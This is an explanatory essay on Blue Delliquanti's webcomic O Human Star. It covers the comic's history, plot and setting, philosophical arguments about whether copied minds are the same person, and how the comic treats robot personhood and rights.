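# O Human Star: Blue Delliquanti's webcomic and its treatment of robot personhood

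## The comic, its author and its story

*O Human Star* is a science fiction webcomic by Blue Delliquanti, a Minneapolis cartoonist who wrote and drew all of it between 2012 and 2020. Its main character, Alastair "Al" Sterling, invented the modern robot. He dies in 2005 and wakes in 2021 in a robot body that looks exactly like his old one, in a city where robots live alongside humans. His old partner, Brendan Pinsky, now shares a house with a teenage robot named Sulla, whose mind began as a copy of Al's. Delliquanti, who uses they/them pronouns, calls the work a "science fiction family drama" on the comic's questions page. The description fits fairly well, since most of the story is about these three living in one house and working out their relationships with each other.

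### Eight years of pages

The comic has eight chapters and 505 pages, according to MetaFilter's *Nothing Is Stranger To Man Than His Own Image* (2020). A review of the first book, *O Human Star volume One* (2021), says the comic started on January 25, 2012, but Delliquanti said February in a 2016 interview, ComicsAlliance's *Blue Delliquanti Brings 'O Human Star' Volume Two To Life*. The January date seems more reliable because it is exact and Delliquanti was recalling the start four years later.

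In the note under the first page, Delliquanti promised eight pages to begin with, then two a week. They kept that up for at least part of the first year. Comic Book Daily's *O Human Star* includes page images with dates in their file names, from page 41 on June 4, 2012 to page 57 on July 30, a rate of two a week. Later the pace dropped to one page a week, with breaks between chapters. Chapter six ran to 73 pages and took about a year and a half. The last story page went up on August 20, 2020, and a farewell illustration followed a week later.

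Readers funded the printed books through Kickstarter campaigns in 2014, 2016 and 2020, according to Dwyer in *Long-running Webcomic O Human Star to End With Third Volume*. Volume one contains chapters one to three. Volume two contains the next two chapters and a side story, "Optimal", and volume three contains the rest and another side story, "Stop". Delliquanti told ComicsAlliance that long science fiction comics with a diverse LGBTQ cast are hard to place with traditional publishers. In an August 2020 farewell note, Delliquanti pointed out that buyers would receive the final book in 2021, the "far off, futuristic year" in which they had set the story. The whole comic is still free to read online.

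### From a dream to an outline

The premise came to Delliquanti in a dream in 2010, while they were in college. An inventor wakes to find that he has a robot body and has been dead for sixteen years. The dream also supplied the melancholy tone and a second robot, an earlier attempt by the inventor's lover to bring him back, who had since become a woman. Delliquanti described the dream in Write On! Radio's *Blue Delliquanti* (2024), an interview given four years after the comic ended.

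Delliquanti was 22 when the first pages appeared and had made very few comics. They half expected to drop the project after a few years, as authors of webcomics often do. But Delliquanti had an ending in mind early, with an outline of the main events leading to it. They told Write On! Radio that they "more or less" reached the conclusion they had planned. In 2016 they told ComicsAlliance that they were only then drawing sequences first drafted nearly six years before, including the climax of chapter five.

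Delliquanti outlined one chapter at a time, then drew it week by week while readers commented. The story grew mostly through its minor characters, who took up more and more of the space between the fixed plot points. The clearest example is Lucille Villas Santos, who runs a company that makes prosthetic limbs. Delliquanti invented her as a foil for the two men, someone who cared about bodies while they cared about artificial minds, but she ended up with her own storyline. Books also influenced the comic. When a reader asked in 2019 whether Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* had influenced the portrayal of Al, Delliquanti answered "Yes, absolutely" and said they were drawn to the idea of someone getting a lost person back and finding them changed, and of the lost person having to come to terms with the change.

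Delliquanti also told Write On! Radio that comics suit this kind of story because a cartoonist can show a character without describing them. A novelist has to pick adjectives and pronouns, while a comic's reader looks at a face and guesses, sometimes wrongly. *O Human Star* depends on this more than a first reading suggests. Contributors to the fan wiki TV Tropes note that many of Al's early scenes have a second meaning once the reader knows how the story ends.

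### Minneapolis, in blue and red

The present-day scenes take place in 2021 in a Minneapolis that the characters call only "the city". Local readers recognized it at once. Delliquanti liked its landmarks, such as the Foshay Tower and the ruined mills on the river, and used its weather to show time passing. Delliquanti also told ComicsAlliance that a few hometown heroes could plausibly shape a city the size of Minneapolis, as the musician Prince had shaped its music scene. Al and Brendan have done so in the comic.

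In this version of history, their work in the early 2000s succeeded. Robots drive cars, serve coffee and have some legal rights, according to ComicsAlliance's 2016 reading guide *Robots and Relationships*. The comic calls a person with an artificial body and mind "synthetic" and a biological human "organic". Few synthetics look human, because some prefer not to and many cannot afford a body as lifelike as Al's or Sulla's. Gimel, the robot who runs the Pinsky household, is visibly a machine. Sulla can fly but passes for a human girl.

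Each page is close to a single color, which shows when the scene happens. The present is blue. The past is red or orange, except for Sulla's own memories, which are green. This lets Delliquanti cut from 2021 to 2001 without a caption. Delliquanti breaks the rule on the first few pages, where Al walks home bleeding and the blood is red on blue. Chapter six stays in the past for so long that Delliquanti promised readers a "jump into the blue once again" in its closing note.

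### What happens

Delliquanti opens with Al's death, skips sixteen years, and moves back and forth in time from chapter two onward. Chronologically, the story begins around 2001, when Brendan comes to work for Al.

Al is gruff and solitary, so Brendan, who is about seventeen years younger and good with people, becomes the one who sells their ideas. Brendan's most important idea turns out to be his argument that the way to true artificial intelligence is to copy a human mind and run the copy in a machine, where it would in time become a distinct person. The two men fall in love, but Al insists on keeping the relationship secret, and everyone else knows them only as business partners.

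In April 2005, after the relationship has gone badly wrong, Al collapses at home from an autoimmune disease, and Brendan finds him. At the hospital, in chapter five, Brendan still introduces himself as Al's business partner, then learns that Al had given him the right to visit and to make medical decisions. As Al is dying, Brendan tries to record his mind. Readers discussing the page that shows this attempt quote his plea, "If you can't hold on for ME, hold on for the copy." Al dies on April 15, and his body goes to the University of Minnesota for study. In a note on that page, Delliquanti explains that the university eventually cremates such bodies and buries the ashes in a modest shared plot, adding that "Al never wanted anything fancy."

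*O Human Star*'s cast page dates Sulla from the next day, April 16, 2005. She was the first robot to resemble a human being perfectly, and she was modeled on Al. Brendan had hoped to get Al back, and when the new robot wakes he asks, "What was the last thing you ever heard me say?" But the recording was incomplete, because Al's brain activity had sunk too low during the scan, as a reader explains under the page about Al's body. As a result, Sulla had the mind of a child. Brendan raised her, and for years he hid what she was even from his friends. As she grew, she realized she was a girl and asked for a girl's body. At the end of chapter six, with Sulla settled in her new life, Brendan finally breaks down and grieves for Al.

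Reviewers have described Sulla's memory in conflicting ways. ComicsAlliance's guide says she has Al's mind but not his memories, while an early Gizmodo notice, *A roboticist meets his transgender robot doppelgänger in O Human Star*, says many of the new artificial beings draw on Al's "own memories and designs". In the comic itself, Sulla grows up with no recollection of having been Al, but pieces of his life come to her in dreams, including what seems to be a violent scene from his childhood. When she asks Al about it, he tells her to ignore it, which readers took both as a lie and as an attempt to protect her.

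The other half of the plot follows Tsade, an early robot model that Brendan had lent to Lucille's company as office help. The staff kept changing its name as a joke. In chapter six Tsade resigns and then files for legal recognition as a person. Later Sulla secretly commissions Tsade to bring back Al. According to TV Tropes, she does this because Brendan missed Al desperately, and she was not Al and could not be. She seems not to have understood the two men's relationship, because she looks shocked when she finds them kissing in chapter seven.

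On February 2, 2021, Al wakes in a copy of his old apartment with his old multitool in his pocket. Two robots modeled on his early designs, a ballerina and a figure with a dog's head, are there to meet him, and the dog-headed one drives him to Brendan's house. Brendan has already seen other people's imitations of Al and takes him for another. He changes his mind when Al says, "Are you just going to stand there?", as he had just before their first kiss. Al assumes that Brendan built him until he learns that Brendan had been keeping the multitool as a present for Sulla's sixteenth birthday and is furious to find it gone.

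Al moves in and is hostile to Sulla at first, calling her a "thing", but he grows fond of her and encourages her to make friends her own age. She joins a study group at the library, where a thoughtful student, Ty Trang, suspects that the two of them have more in common than science. Al and Brendan gradually become close again. But by the end of chapter five, Sulla's friends have found out more about her than she meant them to know, and Al has left the house.

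In the third volume, the characters largely tell each other truths they should have told earlier. Al confronts Tsade, who is blunt to the point of cruelty, and he learns very little. Then he and Brendan talk properly, and Sulla confesses her part. She has blamed herself for not being Al, and the two of them together talk her out of it. A second conversation with Tsade goes better. In it, according to *Comic Strip Review* (2024), Tsade describes the frustration of dealing with human expectations and limits. It closes with the words ["Goodbye Alastair Sterling"].

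Chapter eight takes place some months later. Al has come out as a woman and, with Brendan and Sulla beside her, moves her mind into a new body she has chosen. The comic ends during the transfer, before anyone sees what she looks like. Delliquanti wrote under the last page that the story they had chosen to tell was about an in-between time, "after she thought her life was over and before her life began". The family is together, but Al has admitted to Brendan that she is afraid of what comes next. Lucille now knows about Sulla but has years of secrecy to forgive, and Tsade is working on plans that the comic never fully explains.

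### A line from Čapek

Every chapter ends with a quotation. Chapter seven has one from Ursula K. Le Guin, and the last chapter has the passage that gave the comic its title, from *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek first published in Prague in 1920. The play brought the word "robot" into English, from a Czech word for the forced labor of serfs. Its robots are artificial people who look like flesh and blood and are not made of metal. A factory makes them by the hundred thousand to do the world's work. Delliquanti compared them to the Cylons of the later *Battlestar Galactica* series, who also pass for human. Sulla's name comes from the play too, where the factory gives this man's name to a female robot.

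Čapek's robots rebel and kill almost everyone. In a scene that Blackbird (2022) reprints, the factory's director, Domin, defends himself in what he calls "our last hour" by saying that he had wanted to free people from humiliating labor. Alquist, soon the only human left alive, replies that the shareholders had wanted dividends.

Delliquanti told Write On! Radio that the title comes from a monologue at the very end of the play, about humanity as a light that goes on into the future. They liked the idea that humanity continues whatever people do or make, and connected it with the comic's concern with legacy and with stepping outside what others expect. But Shmoop's *RUR Technology and Modernization Quotes* places the line in the second act, when Fabry, one of the factory's managers, says to a lamp, "O human star, burning without a flicker, perfect flame". He is praising human ingenuity while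 the robots it produced close in to kill him, so the line is much darker in the play than on the cover of the comic. The play's actual ending is closer to what Delliquanti remembered. Alquist, left alone among the robots, sees that one of them, Primus, has become something new and, according to SuperSummary's *Important Quotes*, calls him Adam.

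## Copied minds: are Al and Sulla the same person as Alastair Sterling?

The Al who turns up at Brendan's door looks like Alastair Sterling and remembers being him, but it is harder to say whether he is the same person. When ComicsAlliance asked about the comic's themes in 2016, Delliquanti replied with questions: "Are you defined by your physical characteristics, your memories, or your actions?" Delliquanti then asked what people love about a person, a question Brendan faces for most of the story.

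The cast page on the O Human Star site implies that Al is Sterling brought back and that Sulla is a new person. Al has one entry with two life spans, while Sulla has her own entry and birthday. The page only introduces the characters and doesn't explain why it treats them differently.

### Alike, or one and the same

Two things can be exactly alike and still be separate. Two copies of a book may have identical text, but someone can burn one and keep the other. One thing can also change a great deal and remain the same thing. Brendan is 26 when Al dies and 42 when Al returns, and by then he has raised a child and built up a company. His actions over those years affect what kind of man he has become, but nobody doubts that he is the same person.

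Al's new body is only a likeness of the old one, which went to the university in 2005. Al seems curious about the difference. On his first day he cuts his own hand. Comics and Queeries' *The Outside Reflects the Inside* transcribes the page where Sulla notices and he tells her he wanted to see what it looked like "underneath". Unlike the old body, the new one can fly. One commenter on O Human Star took this as a gift from Sulla, who wanted Al to have the best she had.

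| | The inventor (1961–2005) | The revived Al (from 2021) | Sulla (from 2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Human | Synthetic; looks the same as the inventor's | Synthetic; at first like Al's, then a girl's from age thirteen |
| Memories | His own life | The inventor's life, up to his collapse at home | Her own life, plus fragments of the inventor's in dreams |
| Temperament | Gruff and secretive | The same at first, then slowly more open | Friendly and cheerful, though shy |
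| Upbringing | Abusive; later lives with an uncle | Remembers the inventor's | Brendan raises and teaches her at home |

Some readers traced the differences in temperament to the last row. One commenter on O Human Star argued that a bad environment had made Al closed and negative, while a good one had made Sulla confident. Delliquanti seems to have intended roughly that, but Sulla also started out without Al's memories, so upbringing is not the only difference between them.

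### The argument that Al survived

The English philosopher John Locke thought that memory makes someone the same person over time. In a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, he imagined a prince's consciousness, with all its memories, entering the body of a cobbler. The neighbors would see the cobbler, but Locke held that the person would be the prince and would have to answer for what the prince had done. Al is in much the same position, except that his new body is also a copy of Sterling's.

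Locke's test, taken strictly, is too hard to pass because everyone forgets things. Later philosophers replaced it with psychological continuity, a chain of overlapping links of memory, intention and character. A man of sixty may remember nothing of being ten, but he remembers being thirty, and at thirty he remembered being ten. The best-known modern account is Derek Parfit's, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

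Under this definition, someone who is psychologically continuous with an earlier person is that person. The revived Al is psychologically continuous with the inventor, Alastair Sterling, so he is Sterling, and Sterling survived his own death.

Plenty of evidence supports the claim that Al is the same person as Alastair Sterling. A commenter on O Human Star worked out that his memories run up to the moment when he goes upstairs, sees a note on the pillow and collapses on the bed. He doesn't remember the hospital, but any patient who had lost consciousness would have the same gap. He is as secretive as ever. As The Beat points out, Brendan's last words to him are still fresh in his mind, although Brendan said them sixteen years earlier.

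Al and Brendan's quarrel over the multitool is close to being an argument about identity, though neither man puts it this way. Al calls it a birthday present and tells Brendan, "It's mine." Brendan answers that Al is "not supposed to have the multitool anymore", in the dialogue TV Tropes quotes. Brendan had been treating the tool as a dead man's property that he could pass on to his daughter. If Al is Alastair, the tool never stopped being his, but if he is a new person with Alastair's memories, Sulla has at least as good a claim to it.

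How Al got his memories also matters. Contributors to TV Tropes say that one scan of the dying man produced both robots. But that recording was too poor to give Sulla his memories, so Tsade must have recovered something Brendan could not, or found it elsewhere. In 2016 a reader on Delliquanti's site guessed that the data had come from Sulla herself. A later commenter on O Human Star described Al's memories as "well-reconstructed". If Tsade restored a damaged recording, then Al's experiences caused his memories, as with anyone else, but if Tsade filled the gaps from other sources, some of what Al remembers is closer to biography than memory. Parfit thought that any cause would do, though someone stricter could accept that Al is sincere and still doubt that he is remembering.

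### Running the recording twice

A more serious objection applies even if Al's memories are perfect. Suppose Tsade had built two bodies and run the same recording in both. Each Al would wake up remembering the note on the pillow, and each could go to Brendan's house and convince him with the line from before their first kiss. Philosophers call it branching when two or more later people descend from one earlier mind. Knight discusses a version in which a machine precisely duplicates a traveler, including their hopes and feelings, without destroying the original. This raises the question of whether the traveler's awareness is then in two places at once.

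The two Als cannot both be Alastair. If both were Alastair, they would be the same person, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other. But they are plainly two people. One could be at the library while the other argued with Brendan, and one could die while the other lived. There is also no reason to say that one of them is Alastair and the other isn't. So continuity with Alastair cannot be enough to make someone Alastair. Bernard Williams made this argument in the 1950s about two brothers who both wake up with the memories of Guy Fawkes.

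The usual repair is to add a condition that there must be no rival, so a single successor is Alastair, but if there are two, neither is. This is logically consistent, but it has the strange result that whether Al is Alastair would depend on whether somebody had switched on a second machine, even if nothing about Al changed. The comic may already contain a rival, because Sulla came from the same dying mind sixteen years earlier. If she is continuous enough with Alastair to count, then Al is not Alastair under this rule.

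Parfit answered with a thought experiment in which a surgeon divides a patient's brain and transplants each half into a different body. Both people wake up with the patient's memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, most people would say the patient had lived, and it would be odd to say that the patient died because both halves survived. Yet the patient cannot be identical to both people. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is continuity of memory and character, not identity, and a person can have that continuity with two successors at once.

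On this view, Brendan could stop asking whether the man in his house is really Al. Most of what he could want from Al's survival is already there, including their shared past and the chance to finish their argument. Nobody in the comic reasons this way, but it fairly describes how Brendan comes to live with him.

When Delliquanti posted the page on which Brendan begs the dying Al to hold on for the copy, one commenter there wrote that "Al died in this room" and that no copy, however close, was Al. The commenter took Brendan's own word "copy" as an admission of this, and also objected that Al had never agreed to the procedure. Another reader replied that Al had given Brendan the right to make decisions for him and must have known that copying was possible. This answers the objection about consent fairly well, but not the claim that Al died. The man in the hospital bed loses consciousness and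 never wakes up there, whatever anyone later does with the recording. Parfit would have said that once we know how the two minds are related, there is no further fact about whether "he" wakes up somewhere else. Nothing the copied Al could say or do would settle this, since he would feel like a survivor either way.

Delliquanti seems to favor the view that Alastair survives as Al. Al is frightened before her transfer to a new body in the last chapter, but nobody treats it as her death. It would be odd if the same kind of transfer in chapter one had produced a different person, although in that case the original brain was dead. In a closing note on O Human Star, Delliquanti calls the whole story a "strange intermediate period of Al's existence", which treats the life before and after the death as a single existence.

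### Why Sulla is not a second Alastair

Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) argues that a person continues as whoever carries them on most closely, provided that the successor is close enough and there is no tie. Al is a much closer successor than Sulla. But Al did not exist for sixteen years after the inventor's death, and during that time Sulla was the closest successor. If being the closest were enough, she would have been Alastair Sterling until February 2021 and then stopped being him. Nobody would accept that, so Sulla must not be close enough, whether or not Al exists.

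Sulla gets mostly abilities and habits from Sterling, including what *Comic Strip Review* calls his scientific genius. Both of them pick at things, and both have to work up the nerve to talk to people. A child could get all of this from a parent. Sulla does not remember doing what he did, and she is not carrying out his plans.

Missing memories alone are a weak reason to call Sulla a different person from Alastair. If Al had woken in the hospital in 2005 with total amnesia, Brendan would have told him who he was, and no one would have said that Alastair Sterling was dead. But Al would still have had his own brain and body, and probably an adult's skills and habits, whereas Sulla began with a new body and the mind of a child, and then grew up. So there is no reason to call her Alastair if the body makes the person, and very little if memory does.

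That "very little" consists of Sulla's dreams. Readers of one page of O Human Star were surprised when she woke from a nightmare just as Al does in a flashback, because Brendan had said that she had none of Alastair's memories. But when she dreams about Al bleeding, she goes to him and asks whether anyone ever hit *him*. She treats the dream as part of someone else's life. Parfit holds that continuity comes in degrees, so a little of the inventor may survive in Sulla without making her the inventor.

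Al seems to think about it similarly. In his second conversation with Tsade, he talks about sparing Sulla his own burdens, and readers on O Human Star disagreed about what he meant. One thought he might want Tsade to remove the leftover fragments. Another warned that memories are so interwoven that removing one could unravel the rest. A third pointed to Al's line "I'm not asking for you to do anything" and took him to be a parent who did not want to pass on old fears. On any of these readings, he is worried about someone else, because the burdens would already be Sulla's if she were Alastair.

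The characters in the story conclude that Sulla is a separate person, while the arguments from amnesia and from Nozick come from outside it. Before she existed, Brendan told Al that a copied mind would grow into its own person. In a discussion with the cartoonist Melanie Gillman (Gillman, in *LGBTQ Speculative Fiction*), Delliquanti described the comic as being about what happens when a person's likeness is out of their control and there are several iterations of them, each of which "can go on to live lives of their own". They added that queer and trans people often look back and see themselves as "5 or 6 different people". This second remark is about changes within one life, without copying, and uses "different people" more loosely than a philosopher would. The looser sense fits Al, who changes a great deal while remaining Al.

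### Living with the copies

Brendan takes years to accept his own prediction. His last words to Al while Al was conscious were angry, because he had not realized that Al was ill. When he asks the newly woken robot what it last heard him say, he is testing its memory, but he also seems to hope for forgiveness. Only someone who remembered the quarrel could forgive him for it, so the revived Al can, but Sulla could not, however much of Al's mind she had. This may be the comic's best practical reason for thinking that memory matters.

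Optical Sloth's *Delliquanti, Blue* describes Sulla as the product of one of Brendan's "failed attempts" to bring Al back, and Sulla comes to see herself that way. A reader on O Human Star wondered how often she thought about Brendan's remark about having "a better sense of what you're supposed to be". By the time she confesses her part in Al's return, she knows that she is her own person. Readers of O Human Star noticed that she wrongly thinks the difference is her fault.

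About three years before Al comes back, Brendan takes down old pictures of Sulla from before she was Sulla and talks to a picture of Al about how different she is. Most commenters on O Human Star were moved by the page and thought he had finally stopped waiting for his lover. One was less sure and asked whether he was using Sulla to repair what he had gotten wrong with Al. Another connected the page with a later scene in which Brendan, after a small provocation, tells the revived Al how determined he had been not to let Sulla turn out like Al.

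Al shows his growing affection for Sulla in small ways. He tells her about his own childhood while advising her on how to make friends. When he tells her to ignore the dreams, he touches her cheek, a gesture that a reader on O Human Star called "paternal". He is less at ease with himself, and has a nightmare in which a figure like Brendan tears off his skin and demands to see the real him. Comics and Queeries connects this with Al's hidden gender and with what other people expect of him. It also suggests that Al still doesn't know who he is, despite having the right memories and even the right face.

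Lucille makes prosthetic limbs and now also designs bodies for robots. Delliquanti told ComicsAlliance that they wanted her to have "her own perspective on the question of a technologically-augmented identity". According to *Comic Strip Review*, the side story "Stop" shows her difficulties with prosthetic limbs as a child and, in the present, her work helping the survivors of a car accident. Nobody thinks a new limb makes Lucille a different person, and Sulla remains Sulla through several changes of body. Both cases count against the idea that physical characteristics define a person, but Lucille's shows less about Al because she has kept the brain she was born with.

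She also has more practice than the two inventors at talking about loss. On a page that Delliquanti posted under the words "Someplace new", she talks with Brendan about grief and moving on. A reader commenting on O Human Star liked how much she shares without expecting the same from him. Another, who had recently come out as non-binary, found the page painful because their family was still grieving for someone who had not died. Brendan's situation is partly similar, because he is mourning Al while raising Sulla and cannot yet tell Lucille what Sulla is.

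## What makes a robot a person in the comic

Soon after Al meets Sulla, he asks, "Why the hell is that thing a girl, Brendan?" Brendan replies, in the dialogue TV Tropes quotes, "You can't call them things, Al, they have rights under state law now." Oddly, Brendan defends his daughter against the insult with a general point about the law.

Having a mind, being respected as a person and holding legal rights are separate, and Delliquanti's robots often have one without the others. Brendan loved Sulla as a daughter for years before any law protected her. Tsade could think and plan while the staff at Lucille's company were still making jokes with the robot's name. By 2021 robots have some legal rights, but many work as servants, and people still talk about them carelessly.

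### Rights under state law

Brendan does not list the rights, and neither do reviewers such as ComicsAlliance and Comics and Queeries. The plot gives a rough idea of what a robot can do. Tsade leaves a job, files legal papers and later takes on private work, and robots sit and buy food in cafés.

Brendan claims only what "state law" provides, which suggests that synthetics' legal status is limited, though he may just be speaking loosely. American states make most of the law on contracts, property and families, but citizenship is a federal matter. A synthetic in Minneapolis might be able to sign a lease without being a citizen, and might lose that right by moving to Wisconsin.

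Tsade seeks recognition in a flashback set when Sulla is about twelve, roughly four years before Al's return. Readers of *Page 63. Whoopsie-doodle* pointed out that Tsade is a letter of the Hebrew alphabet. Gimel is too, so both were probably model names at first. Lucille's staff had jokingly changed Tsade's name, most recently to "Tuba". One reader thought these jokes could have shown Tsade that nobody in the office had considered whether a robot might deserve self-determination.

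Tsade resigned before anyone had agreed that the robot was an employee. The resignation was a claim to some standing, because a company can return a borrowed machine, but only someone who holds a job can resign from it.

Tsade originally asked for legal recognition as "sentient", which means able to feel. A reader objected that animals are sentient too, and that Tsade wanted equality with people and should claim to be "sapient", or able to reason. Delliquanti thanked the reader and updated the dialogue. The new word suits Tsade, who reasons well and shows little feeling. Sapience would make a poor general test of personhood, though, since a newborn baby cannot reason and is still a person in law.

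Several readers took this filing to be the start of the rights that Brendan mentions in 2021, and one commenter on O Human Star's *Page 55. Meanwhile* credited Tsade with being the first AI to emancipate itself. The dates fit, since Tsade has to ask for recognition in about 2017, four years before Brendan tells Al that robots have rights.

### The café

In chapter three, Sulla takes Al out to see the city, and they stop at a café where many of the customers are robots. Comics and Queeries transcribes the scene panel by panel. Al is nervous because every robot there has looked at him. Sulla hands him a bag marked "SYN" and tells him not to worry. She says the robots can see that he is synthetic but probably don't know more than that.

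Sulla tells Al that the two of them are "really lucky". Synthetic people can change how they look more freely than organic people can at the start. But the technology for a body that could pass for human is "still super-duper expensive". Sulla has hers because of Brendan, and most other synthetic people can't afford one yet. She says only "who knows?" about Al's body, which on a second reading is a dodge, because she commissioned it.

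While Sulla explains the cost, Delliquanti draws the café's employee taking a cookie out of a case with tongs. The employee's arms are plainly mechanical, her hair looks like wire, and the top half of her face is a visor. The next panel shows Sulla's own smooth arms on the table. Sulla then says that synthetics can spot each other but most organic people would never notice anything different about her, and that "there's a kind of freedom in that, too."

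Money buys Sulla a body that suits her and the option of going unnoticed. The employee may want neither, and a commenter on O Human Star saw no reason for machines to aspire to look human. But as long as most synthetics cannot afford a human-looking body, nobody can tell which of them look like machines by choice.

Another commenter on O Human Star took the money problem further. If a robot's mind can move to a newer body, then perhaps only rich robots can live forever, and the rest would have to sell their old bodies for scrap to afford new ones. A third reader doubted that machines would be immortal, citing ten-year-old laptops. The worry about wealth still seems fair, because Al's happy move to a new body in the last chapter takes place in the household of the man who runs the world's leading robotics company.

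### Where robots live and work

Delliquanti shows more of the city's robots in chapter four, on *Page 30. An interesting part of town*. Faceless robots sit around a table with folded cards in front of them, and readers guessed that they were trading parts or playing *Dungeons & Dragons*. One reader called the area "the synthetic slums". Another asked whether things were really as sunny as the ballerina had told Al when he woke up. A third described Al as remembering a talk with Brendan about how truly sentient robots could change the world overnight, and remarked on how little had changed.

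In *Some thoughts on O Human Star*, the blogger p-h-lee (2015) described the robots as second-class citizens who have second-class jobs as butlers, assistants and drivers, and who end up in ghettos if they cannot afford to pass for human. The jobs are easy to confirm from Gimel and the café employee. The claim about ghettos is harder to judge, because a robot neighborhood could result from discrimination, low wages or robots' preference for each other's company. ComicsAlliance described robots "living within the community alongside humans", which is a different impression, though both could be true of the same city.

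Sulla also faces a kind of prejudice that the state's law does not help her with. Ty, the student she likes, doesn't know she is a robot and talks in front of her about not wanting people to react as if "I'm a robot or something", a remark that TV Tropes lists as innocently insensitive. Passing as human protects Sulla from direct insults, but she also hears what people say when they think no robots are present. When her secret came out, some commenters on O Human Star expected Ty not to mind much, while another thought Ty would first have to confront "some learned bigotry".

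### Who counts as a person

According to p-h-lee, Delliquanti handles artificial intelligence better than almost all other science fiction because the comic's robots have low status. Most stories about AI focus on whether the machine is better or worse than a human at something, and they assume that a program with enough ability is clearly a person. But the histories of slavery, racism and patriarchy show that people have often denied personhood to others just as capable as themselves. People have also granted it to animals, plants and even objects. p-h-lee therefore argues that social standing, not capability, determines who counts as a person. The robots in the comic are fighting for respect and civil rights.

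This is a good description of how societies behave. In a *Yale Law Journal* essay on AI, Forrest makes a similar point about the United States, where the law has never had a single definition of a person and has at times granted more or less of that status depending on gender and race.

But p-h-lee's conclusion goes further than the history supports. If personhood were only social standing, then an enslaved man in 1850 was not a person, and the people who enslaved him made no mistake about him. To say that they *denied* his personhood implies that he was already a person, whatever they thought. The usual evidence is that he could think, suffer and make plans as well as they could. So having a mind matters to who ought to count as a person, even if it has often failed to get people recognized. Most of the argument survives this correction, because nobody in the café doubts that the employee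 can do her job, but her ability doesn't give her equal standing.

The correction leaves room for another objection. Nobody has to prove that other humans have inner lives, but people disagree about whether machines do. Delliquanti can skip this dispute for Al and Sulla because both come from a recording of a human mind. A reader who accepts that the recording works will accept that they feel things. The green pages also help by showing parts of Sulla's life from the inside, which nobody can see with a real machine. On this view, *O Human Star* is about how to treat artificial people once everyone knows they are people, and has little bearing on machines built some other way.

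Tsade is the exception, if readers have understood the dialogue correctly. In 2018, commenters on Delliquanti's *Chapter 6, Page 71* said that Tsade was not modeled on a human mind. One called the robot a "conglomerate" AI, built from the bottom up, that became sentient even though it should not have been capable of sentience. Another wrote of a "wholly synthesized consciousness". A later commenter on O Human Star guessed instead that Tsade and the ballerina were both copies of parts of Al. Still later, a reader there agreed with Al that Tsade was something different, "Not a non-person, but something that is not grounded in humanity."

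If those readers are right, Brendan's theory of artificial intelligence was at best incomplete, because Tsade's mind was not made by copying. The theory would also explain how he could raise one robot as his daughter and lend out another as office help, since he seems to have thought that only the first could be a person. Tsade's looks must also have made it harder for him to see a person there. A commenter on O Human Star admitted that it is "terribly easy" to see an AI as a nifty machine when it has a shapeless piece of metal for a head.

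Readers did not find Tsade easy to like, either. The commenter on O Human Star who praised the robot for emancipating itself also called it "a machine – through and through", and contrasted it with everyone else in the story, who were fragile and had boundaries to respect. That reader was willing to give Tsade rights but seemed less sure about sympathizing with it.

The example of Tsade only partly answers the objection. Readers accept that the robot has a mind because Delliquanti decided it does, just as they accept that Sulla can fly. An engineer who met a real Tsade would have only the robot's behavior as evidence, which is why people dispute whether real machines could have minds.

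### What Brendan owed Sulla

In the discussion with Gillman, the cartoonist Dylan Edwards pointed out that robots are "explicitly manufactured for a purpose" and that other people have chosen their job for them. The robot might answer, "okay but what if I don't??" Delliquanti added that an artificial being can develop a much broader perspective than the one human society programmed into it. Edwards was talking about robots as a metaphor for queer and trans lives, but the description is literally true of three robots in *O Human Star*. Tsade was made to do office work, Sulla to bring Al back, and the revived Al to make Brendan happy.

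Sulla had the worst of these jobs, because she could not do it. Tsade was at least able to run errands.

To his credit, Brendan gave up the purpose he had built her for and kept her as his child. *O Human Star volume One* says that he built her first body gradually. A commenter on Delliquanti's *Chapter 5, Page 26* argued that his attempt to copy the dying Al was partly selfish but also a decision to take on "care and responsibility" for what would become the two men's child, whether or not he understood this yet. That reading is generous, since Brendan was begging for Al, not planning a family. But he had reason to expect that a copy would diverge from Al, because years earlier, when the two men were discussing how copies drift away from their originals, one of them had said, "It's only a copy from that initial point", a line that a reader of Delliquanti's *Chapter 2, Page 31* picked out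 with delight.

Readers of the deathbed page disputed whether Al consented, but his consent would only settle what Brendan owed Al. Sulla, like any child, could not agree to anything before she existed, so what Brendan owed her must concern how he treated her afterward.

Brendan did well by Sulla in most ways, but he was wrong to teach her secrecy. Narrative Investigations' *Webcomic Review* (2015) reports that Delliquanti wrote plainly in the notes under the pages that Al and Brendan were not the best role models for Sulla, because they had concealed so much in their own lives. Hiding her was reasonable while the law gave her no protection, but Brendan was also hiding her from Lucille, who would probably have helped.

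Sulla then makes a person herself, less carefully than Brendan did. In a scene from Comics and Queeries' *An Uncanny Resemblance*, at breakfast on Al's first morning in the house, she notices that he hasn't changed his clothes. He says that "the guys that made me" gave him only one set. Sulla looks a little confused and says, "That seems like a crappy thing to do." She may really be surprised, since Tsade handled most of the mechanical work. But she is one of the people she is criticizing, and she has done more serious things than leave him with one set of clothes. She has brought Al back for someone else's sake without being able to ask him, and she lets him go on believing that Brendan did it. She knows better than anyone what it is like to be made as a present for Brendan, though being fifteen excuses a good deal.

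### BINA48, chatbots and the law

Delliquanti has compared the comic with real AI at least twice. In ComicsAlliance's *A Queerer World* (2016), they said that robotics had turned out to be "way queerer" than they expected. Their example was Martine Rothblatt, a trans woman who made a fortune in satellite radio and commissioned BINA48, a robot bust of her wife, Bina. Like Brendan's project, it was an attempt to copy a partner, although the real Bina was alive at the time. Delliquanti said the robot had the intelligence of a three-year-old, which overestimated what was essentially a chatbot with a robotic face.

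Delliquanti also told ComicsAlliance that they had knowingly departed from real robotics by crediting the breakthrough to a single famous figure, more as happens with Apple. This makes the comic's ethics simpler, because Sulla can go downstairs and argue with the man who made her, whereas real AI systems are usually made by companies.

Delliquanti was more critical by October 2024, when they spoke to Write On! Radio. They recalled a programmer who had lost a close friend and built a chatbot from the friend's old texts and emails because he wanted to talk to them again. Delliquanti found this interesting, and it is close to what Brendan wanted. But they added, "I don't think we're at the point where we can create people", and described current systems as reworking existing material. They objected to companies using art, writing and music without consent and "flattening it from a person into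 a product". One harm they cited was junk guidebooks for mushroom foragers, with fake pictures and garbage text. A forager who cannot identify a mushroom leaves it alone, but Delliquanti thought these tools make no allowance for not knowing something, and wished the people responsible "read more science fiction".

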